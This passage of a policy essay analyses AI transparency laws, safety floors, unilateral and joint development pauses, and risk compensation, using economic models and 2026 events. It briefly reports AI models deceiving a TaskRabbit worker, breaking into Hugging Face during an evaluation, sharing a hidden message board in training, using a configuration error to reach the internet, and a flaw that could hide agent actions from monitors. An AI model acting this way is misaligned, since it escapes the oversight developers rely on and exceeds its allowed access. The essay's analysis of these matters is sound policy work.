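The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for much more. Its Model Report must contain every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a comparison with human scores where applicable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers send the report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact only what national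 security laws require. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim one without delay. Developers must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

**Safety methods.** The states rely more on publication for safety methods. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it protects unreleased weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a detailed account of how it handles them.

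Competitors can learn from a developer's framework what results would make the developer hold a model back. If the developer relaxes its rules, competitors can see the change within a month and might relax their own. Disclosure might also stop competitors from suspecting that the developer has secretly relaxed its rules.

From 2028, independent auditors will also check developers' compliance with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

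The state laws define critical safety incidents narrowly. These incidents include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Developers report them to a state office, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

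The states will compile anonymized yearly reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that competitors may still be able to tell which one was involved in an incident. If a report includes one loss of control in a year when only one company had an outage and delayed a launch, competitors will infer that it happened there. But the news may be many months old by then.

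EU incident reports contain more that would interest a competitor, including an analysis of the causes, the inputs that led to the failure and any safeguards those inputs bypassed. These reports, too, go to authorities rather than competitors.

**Release plans.** The state laws require developers to publish a model's release date, but only in the report that accompanies the release. In the EU, a developer following the code has to tell the AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. It should also describe important changes in risk. The European Commission's examples include new architectures that materially improve efficiency and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models.

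Article 52 of the AI Act can produce an even earlier signal, months before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold. The Act presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

A rival would want this information most, because it covers how far ahead a developer is and how it got there. EU officials have to keep it confidential, but someone could leak or steal it, and an office that holds several companies' plans is an attractive target. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes that developers must also give necessary information to businesses that build a model into their own products. This documentation is less sensitive, but some of those businesses may also compete with the developer.

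Under the state laws, a developer that fears exposing its plans can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Neither sum would mean much to a company with billions in revenue, so a developer might not comply if it thought a disclosure would make it lose the race.

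### What competitors already know

Developers disclosed a lot before these laws existed. OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation, published in March 2023, described tests of the model's hacking ability and its attempts to get chemical compounds, as well as a test in which it sent deceptive messages to a TaskRabbit worker. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also lets them satisfy the release-day duty with a system card, which several of them already produced.

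Companies also announce capabilities before release when it suits them. OpenAI published benchmark scores for its o3 model in December 2024 and released a version of the model in April 2025. Rivals had almost four months' notice, more than any public disclosure duty in the four regimes would have given them. OpenAI presumably wanted customers, investors and recruits to know the scores and accepted that competitors would see them too.

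The clearest case of a company hurrying because of a rival's AI followed a product launch. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", as The New York Times reported that December. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and a promotional example contained a factual error about the James Webb telescope. The error doesn't prove that Google cut safety work. The episode shows how much a competitor can learn from using a product for a few days, without an evaluation report.

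The public parts of the laws seem unlikely to tip off competitors as Shevlane and colleagues feared. A summary published on release day cannot prompt a competitor to release first. A competitor may learn from the summary how far behind it is and hurry its next model, but it would have learned most of that from the released model.

A risk assessment disclosed under these laws may reveal how much a model would help with a weapon without its safeguards. A competitor can't easily learn this by using the model's public website, where the safeguards are in place. The information probably matters more to a foreign military than to a company selling office software.

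The laws also make companies disclose information they would not choose to advertise. A launch announcement usually features a model's best results. A competitor that sees only those may overestimate how far behind it is or how mature the technology is, much as Washington overestimated Soviet missile numbers after Khrushchev's boasts. Requiring companies to describe weaknesses, backed by a ban on materially misleading statements about risk, could correct that impression.

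The California Legislature listed competition among the benefits of transparency, along with accountability and public trust. Legislators probably had in mind companies competing to be more trustworthy. But if customers reward speed and capability more than safety, transparency could intensify competition on speed and capability instead. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, which is too short to tell from release dates which kind of competition has followed.

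### Published prices and published inventions

In other industries, mandatory disclosure has sometimes made firms compete less. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual suppliers actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped that buyers would compare the prices and push them down. Instead, average prices of those grades rose 15% to 20% within a year, as Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

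The study found little support for a building boom or a shortage of capacity as the cause of the price rise. Its preferred explanation is that a secret discount pays well only while rivals don't know about it. Once everyone could see the discounts, each supplier expected the others to match them and had less reason to offer any. The study mainly compares prices before and after publication, so it can't fully exclude other causes, but the increase is large and the mechanism is plausible.

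AI safety frameworks resemble the concrete prices in that disclosure helps competitors notice changes sooner. A developer that quietly drops a slow test gains an advantage until its competitors notice, and a duty to publish changes within 30 days shortens that period. Softer competition harmed concrete buyers, but it could be beneficial in AI because a developer gains less from relaxing a rule if it expects rivals to notice and copy the change.

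The comparison has two weaknesses, however. The Danish authority published the prices customers had actually paid, whereas a framework describes what a developer intends to do. The Illinois audits may narrow this gap between plans and practice. Prices are also easier to compare, because each is a single number for a standard product. Two frameworks can use the same words for very different amounts of testing, so a competitor may not recognize a cut in testing.

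Patents provide evidence on disclosing how something works, which is a different kind of content. Before late 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. Since then, under a 1999 law, it has published most new applications 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared US patents with European patents for the same inventions, since the law did not affect the European patents. The law brought US publication forward by about two years.

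After the change, later inventors cited the US patents more often and sooner, a sign that knowledge was spreading faster. Overlap between very similar patents fell, which suggests that fewer people were duplicating each other's work. Listed companies more exposed to the change also increased their research spending, by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure. But in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (2021), Kim and Valentine found more innovation at companies whose rivals revealed relatively more, and less at companies that revealed relatively more themselves.

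The EU filings on new architectures and training techniques come closest to patent applications. The patent evidence suggests that if the AI Office published them, competitors would copy faster and spending on development would rise, which is a reason to keep them confidential. The evidence applies much less to the short risk summaries required by the American laws, because those summaries don't explain how to build anything. For safety methods, faster copying is the goal, and disclosure would also help developers avoid repeating each other's failed safeguards.

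The patent system offers legal protection and a delay before publication, both of which AI disclosure lacks. A patent holder can sue someone who uses the invention without permission, so publication doesn't destroy its advantage, but a developer whose unpatented training method became public would usually have no such protection. The patent office also waits 18 months before publishing an application, by which time a frontier model may be several generations old. A disclosure rule with a long delay would therefore help competitors much less than one that applied at release.

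### Changing what there is to report

Disclosure can also do harm by changing how the disclosing party behaves, even if competitors learn nothing useful. The best-studied example is surgery. In 1990 New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but imperfectly, so surgeons could still improve their published results by turning away the sickest patients.

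Schneider and Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). In the survey, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested this with Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. It compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the two states published report cards. After publication, bypass surgery shifted toward healthier patients, and outcomes worsened for sicker ones. The study concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

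*Improving the outcomes of coronary artery bypass surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the state's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found a comparable fall in Massachusetts, which did not publish surgical outcomes, so part of New York's improvement would probably have happened without disclosure.

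Published evaluation results are the closest equivalent in AI to surgeons' report cards, which surgeons can improve by turning away very sick patients. A developer often decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model, and less thorough testing makes the model look safer. A developer could also train the model to pass known tests without making it any safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They suggest that auditors keep some tests private. The EU code offers partial protection through its random samples and its requirement to provide every relevant result, whereas the American laws leave much of the choice of tests to the developer.

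Incident reporting can create a similar temptation. In California, the 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can run from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents, whereas surgeons couldn't avoid finding out that a patient had died.

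Disclosure may also make people feel freer to act badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them suggestions. When the experimenters paid advisers for accurate estimates, the average suggestion was about $16. When they paid advisers for high estimates without telling the estimators, it was about $20. When the estimators knew about this conflict of interest, it rose to about $24. The estimators then discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, and their estimates were higher than when they didn't know about the conflict.

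A developer's published warning could work in the same way. Managers who have told the public about a model's risk may feel less responsible for reducing it, and customers may not know how much more cautious to be. The Illinois audit is an even closer match, since the auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. But the act also forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

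The coin experiment also left out two restraints on AI developers. Its advisers could exaggerate without penalty, while the state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The advisers also could not avoid their conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), a duty to disclose made them more likely to avoid the conflict. A developer that has to publish an embarrassing test result can likewise fix the model before release.

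## Safety rules that are weak or bind only some developers

The disclosure laws mainly require developers to describe their safety work. Safety standards and pauses act more directly, by setting a level that products must reach or by stopping some of the work. But either can still lower safety, because a standard for one company can let another do less, and a pause by a careful developer can let its rivals get ahead.

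### A minimum that binds only the specialist

For many AI products, a developer trains a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

The regulator announces the rule first, and the companies agree on how to split their revenue. The developer then raises the model's safety from 0 to β₀, which costs it c₀β₀². The specialist takes safety from β₀ to its final level, β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The profits are

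developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, then without a rule each company adds safety until another unit would cost it 0.5, which is its share of the revenue from that unit. Each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

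Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below its current level of 0.5. The developer can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. That costs the specialist 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

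The developer couldn't have gained this way without the rule. If it had invested nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The rule obliges the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the developer no longer loses earnings by investing too little.

A weaker floor can do more damage. A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than its original profit of 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. The specialist can afford to do all the work as long as the floor is no higher than 0.5. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety to the level of the floor. Floors below 0.375 have no effect, while a floor just above 0.375 does the most harm, cutting safety by almost a quarter.

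The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, with revenue still split equally.

| Floor for developer | Floor for specialist | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
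| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor for the specialist alone raises safety in this example. The developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from walking away and takes all the profit. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist also double safety, and leave both companies better off than without a rule.

The companies could not have reached that outcome by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by investing 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would have foreseen this and invested less. The two floors make the promises credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

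Laufer and colleagues prove that if a safety floor binds only the specialist, some floor below the unregulated level of safety will backfire. The proof assumes that costs are quadratic, revenue is proportional to safety, and each company gets some share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors grows with the developer's share. In the example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets 80%. In the paper's own worked example, the companies can also renegotiate after the rule is introduced. The developer's share then rises to almost 88% and the developer invests 0.245, but safety still ends at 0.49. In nearly 50,000 simulated games where the companies also invested in performance, floors again backfired when they were slightly too low and fell mostly on the specialist.

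The theorem shows that a harmful floor exists, but not that a regulator would choose it. A regulator that knows how safe products already are can avoid the problem by setting the floor at that level or higher. In practice, safety is hard to reduce to one number, and a standard that only requires the industry's existing minimum could easily fall in the harmful range. Developers already meet such a floor, so it would prevent no harm if they carried on as before, and any harm it induces would make it backfire.

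The model also assumes perfect compliance and a specialist that can make up for anything the developer leaves out. The second assumption is doubtful, because a company that sells medical software can test a chatbot's advice about drug doses but can hardly remove dangerous knowledge of pathogens from someone else's model. If the specialist can't compensate, it can't meet the standard, and a developer that neglects safety loses a customer. A developer with many customers also has less to gain from neglect if some of them are unregulated and won't fill the gap. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, since otherwise unregulated safety in the simple model would already be 0 and a floor couldn't lower it.

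An example of a rule that could backfire in this way would be a law that sets safety standards for medical or hiring software but imposes no duties on the company that trained the underlying model. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't fit this description because they impose their duties on model developers.

### When one developer holds back

Rules can also bind some developers but not their direct competitors. A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, a size threshold exempts small ones, and a company's own policy binds only that company. The most extreme case is a developer that pauses while its competitors continue.

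Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company called its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet" based on this reasoning. A report summarized by Fudan University similarly argued that a laboratory that pauses alone will fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. According to the report, a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verified conditions.

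A pause by one careful developer makes things worse only if its rivals keep going, a less careful one takes the lead, and that lead does more harm than the pause prevents.

When one developer pauses, its rivals might slow down or speed up. The pause relieves some of the pressure on them to keep up, and it shows that a well-informed competitor is worried. But they may also see a chance to pull ahead.

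A developer with a large enough lead can pause and stay ahead. For example, one that is four months ahead and pauses for six weeks is still two and a half months ahead. A developer that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses, although it may recover with its next model.

A developer's claim that its rivals are less careful is harder to check, and every developer can believe it. If they all do, none of them pauses, even though at most one can be right.

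A pause may be worth it even if a careless rival gains. In an invented example, a careful developer has a 60% chance of building the decisive AI system and would run a 5% risk of disaster, while its rival would run a 10% risk. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. A pause gives the careful developer time to reduce its own risk to 2%, but its chance of winning falls to 50%. The overall risk is now 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The safety work alone would have removed 1.8 percentage points of risk, and the weaker position adds back 0.8, so the offset ratio is about 0.44. If the developer had reduced its own risk only to 4%, the two effects would have cancelled out. A pause that produces no safety improvement is the worst kind, because it only raises the rival's chance of winning.

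Experts seem to regard competition as dangerous but manageable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity rating among 24 risks, and the experts gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adopted further safeguards. With practical safeguards, the average estimate fell to 10% or less, though it stayed above 10% for five other risks.

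### Do rivals answer restraint with restraint?

The AI researcher The Anh Han and his colleagues have modeled races to develop AI using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have succeeded for others. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that players who ignore safety win short races, which harms society. But private and social interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and race length, so a rule applied everywhere can suppress beneficial risk-taking. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022), players could choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and signatories who broke it were punished. This led to good outcomes for society in every short race the paper considered. A pledge that a company can withdraw without penalty gives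 its rivals much less assurance.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player in front then won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were tied.

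Choosing unsafe development also brought a risk of a setback, which wiped out the earnings of a player who won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had made that choice, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For players who make the same choice every round, the experimenters' rules imply the following expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a race.

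| Maximum setback risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

In the group where the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, a player does better by matching the rival. Two safe players each do well there, and neither gains by turning permanently unsafe, which fits the argument for a joint pause. But a safe player facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing, which fits the argument against pausing alone.

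The players didn't respond to risk as Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment. They chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis looked at players who had just chosen safe development in a level race. Their odds of choosing unsafe development next were almost twice as high if their rival had just made an unsafe choice.

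The effect of race position is less certain, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. When the player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slight increase in those odds.

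The experiment's findings are mildly encouraging about how rivals would respond if one developer paused alone. Players tended to make safer choices when they had seen the other player show restraint and when they were further ahead, and a pause would put rivals in both positions. The developer that paused may be the greater danger, since it might cut corners later to catch up. But each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the analysis can't establish that one player's caution caused the other's. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI developer can impose much of the harm on other people.

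Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy. When players mostly imitate success, always playing unsafe dominates at the lowest risk level. At the middle level, starting unsafe and then copying dominates, since one early unsafe move can win a race without accumulating much risk. At the highest level, starting safe and then copying dominates. Always playing safe doesn't dominate at any level. The version that best fits the experiment includes a lot of random behavior, so the model explains the broad pattern better than individual choices.

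### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition follows from the argument that pausing can hand the lead to a competitor, since a developer that is far ahead can stop for a while and stay ahead. But it removes the commitment in a close race, where race models often predict the most corner-cutting. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous their AI systems were.

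Developers soon had reasons to stop anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company then discovered that models in training had shared a makeshift message board for months, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The next day, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among developers to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that AI developers had no such formal agreement.

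The four biggest AI developers then publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on September 12, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed the training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

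OpenAI used the September pause for safety work, blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

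On September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported. Google must have trained the model well before then, so the announcement wasn't a response to OpenAI's pause. But Google had endorsed a slower pace on September 12, and that didn't keep it from announcing a stronger model 18 days later.

Anthropic paused next. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that he presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The delay will last at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security,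 more than 100 other employees are following, and the company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its pledge to do so. It may have thought its lead was secure enough to meet its new condition for pausing, or that a short delay would do it little harm. It was still willing to pause without the pledge, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

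OpenAI replied a few hours later with an essay in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that developers would have to prove they had reliable protections against the risks of a higher level of capability before moving to it. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently. The limit would be hard to enforce if measurements can't be compared across companies.

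These cases don't yet show that a developer who pauses alone loses the lead to a less careful one. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month and Anthropic's has barely begun, while the effects of a missed training run may take much longer to appear. According to Yahoo Finance, as cited by UA.News, the consequences might show in the second half of 2027 if Anthropic's delay runs past January. It is also hard to divide OpenAI and Anthropic into careful and careless developers, since each has slowed down while competing with the other and both have had agents behave in ways they didn't intend.

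Investors don't seem to have punished the delay. Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when Amodei announced it, and its shares rose 16% that day. But a broker had just begun recommending the shares and the company had just entered a major stock index, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the pause. The journalist Reed Albergotti suggested they might like it because each stronger model costs far more than the last, and a slower race makes it easier to see how a developer will earn a profit. If he is right, restraint costs a developer less money than the usual argument assumes, but it is also weaker evidence of good faith.

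A joint pause would avoid giving any one developer the lead, but companies may not be free to arrange one. Competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law could remove that obstacle, and Amodei wants one that covers only companies at or near the frontier. He hasn't said how close to the frontier a company must be for the law to apply. If it exempts a developer that is six months behind, that developer could take the lead while the law holds back the companies ahead of it.

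### Progress saved up during a pause

Another objection to a pause applies even when every developer stops training. During the pause, manufacturers keep making better chips, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and developers keep raising money. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once, so capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. Writers on AI often call this saved-up potential an overhang.

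How much progress accumulates during a pause depends on what the pause covers. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller research projects were continuing at Anthropic and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. This supports a modest version of the objection. Anthropic has also moved many engineers off capability work, so it can save up less progress. A long pause might reduce that progress further, since investors have less reason to buy chips that nobody is allowed to use.

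Developers also can't turn all the accumulated resources into a better model as soon as a pause ends. A large training run takes time, and some faults appear only at full scale. Suppose capabilities normally advance by one unit a month and everyone pauses for six months. If developers recover half of the missed progress when the pause ends, their first new models will be three units better than the last ones before the pause, but three units worse than they would have been without it. Even if developers recover all six units, they only return to their original path.

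The pause does harm, then, only if the jump itself is dangerous. It could be dangerous because testers and regulators would never see the models in between, where they might have caught a problem while it was still small. Safety researchers might also learn less during the pause if they need stronger models to study. But they gain six months in which capabilities don't get further ahead of them. The pause is probably worth a moderate jump if it ends with better monitoring and tests, but probably not if developers spend it preparing the largest possible training run.

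The first models trained after the 2026 pauses might provide some evidence of whether a pause is followed by a burst of saved-up progress. But Anthropic won't start the main training of its model until January at the earliest, and OpenAI's interruption was too short to distinguish such a burst from the ordinary difference between two models.

Limiting the speed of AI development could prevent a jump in capabilities more directly than stopping development. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Safety work can continue during that time. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could lengthen. Until such a law exists, the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, and a rival that immediately uses each new model for capabilities research gains up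 to two weeks each time.

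## Safety progress that speeds up development

Safety work could speed up AI development. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays capabilities research but not safety work, on the assumption that safety work doesn't have this effect. When each use of a technology becomes safer, developers may use it more or build riskier versions of it, which economists call risk compensation. A safety technique may make models more capable or easier to sell, which is known as spillover. Solving one problem may also remove a developer's reason for holding back a model that still has other problems.

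### More use of a safer technology

Suppose companies deploy an AI agent 1,000 times a year and 1 deployment in 100 causes an accident, so there are 10 accidents a year. A new safeguard halves the accident rate, and companies respond by tripling deployments to 3,000. Accidents rise to 15 a year. The safeguard would have prevented 5 accidents if deployments had stayed the same, but the extra deployments add 10, so the offset ratio is 2 (10 divided by 5). If companies had only doubled deployments, accidents would have stayed at 10.

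The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model of when such a response is likely. Others do an amount of safety work S, and a single developer then chooses a level of capability C. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S), where e is 2.718. The developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without AI at k, and a world with safe AI at C + k. It therefore maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

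A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/S. These effects balance when C = S − k, so each extra unit of safety work leads the developer to add one unit of capability. If k is 0, the chance of survival is always 37%, however much safety work others do. If k is positive, meaning the developer prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, more safety work makes survival less likely. The table sets k to 1 and also shows the effect of a ceiling on useful capability.

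| Safety work S | Capability, no ceiling | Chance of survival | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When there is a ceiling on what people can gain from recklessness, safety work does harm at first but eventually does good. Aviation probably followed this path. If planes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer total crashes than there are today. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further improvements made flying much safer.

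A safeguard's effect on development also depends on which models it makes safer. If it mainly helps with very capable models, the developer has more reason to build them, but the developer has less reason to do so if the safeguard improves a moderately capable model it already planned to release.

A commenter on the post objected that developers weren't holding back much for safety's sake, so safety progress wouldn't speed them up much. The post's author mostly agreed but expected this to change as AI became more dangerous. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this change has begun. When a developer pauses because it doesn't trust its safeguards, as OpenAI did in September, better safeguards can lead directly to more capability.

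### Safety knowledge in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to increase performance. Robert Trager and four colleagues modeled this in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, has summarized the paper. In their model, each developer chooses among combinations of safety and performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets developers move to a higher level at a risk they find acceptable. The added risk from higher performance can cancel the whole safety gain.

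If developers are already close to the highest performance their resources allow, they can't respond to a safety improvement by raising performance much further, so any improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, since they are then most likely to be near that limit. When developers are moderately careful, small safety improvements may not reduce risk at all, and only a large one is sure to. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit.

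Total risk rises in this model only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result is very unlikely to apply in practice.

A related model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, can be used to estimate how much of a safety gain developers would give back. Each developer divides its computing power between performance, Xp, and safety, Xs. Its performance is p = B·Xp^β, and its safety is

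s = A·Xs^α / p^θ,

where s is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster. A higher θ means that better performance makes safety harder to achieve. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and A represents safety knowledge.

In an example with two identical developers, α and β are 0.5, θ is 1, and a disaster causes each developer a loss equal to half the value of the prize. Each starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the total risk is 19%. If A doubled and neither developer reacted, the total risk would fall to about 10%. But in the model's solution, each developer would cut its spending on safety by 26% and raise its spending on performance by 29%, so the total risk would fall only to 13%. The offset ratio is about a third, which means better knowledge still reduces the risk considerably.

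Stafford and colleagues found larger reversals in their model of two states that choose between waiting and deploying a stronger or weaker version of a technology. In one example, the states' enmity is 0.3 and one of them is ahead. When each use of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both can hold off and use the weaker version if they draw level. The example's values then imply a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster. If research cuts the risk of each use from 21% to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they can, and the chance of disaster rises to 17%. Even if the risk fell to 5%, the lowest value in the example, the chance of disaster would be slightly over 5%.

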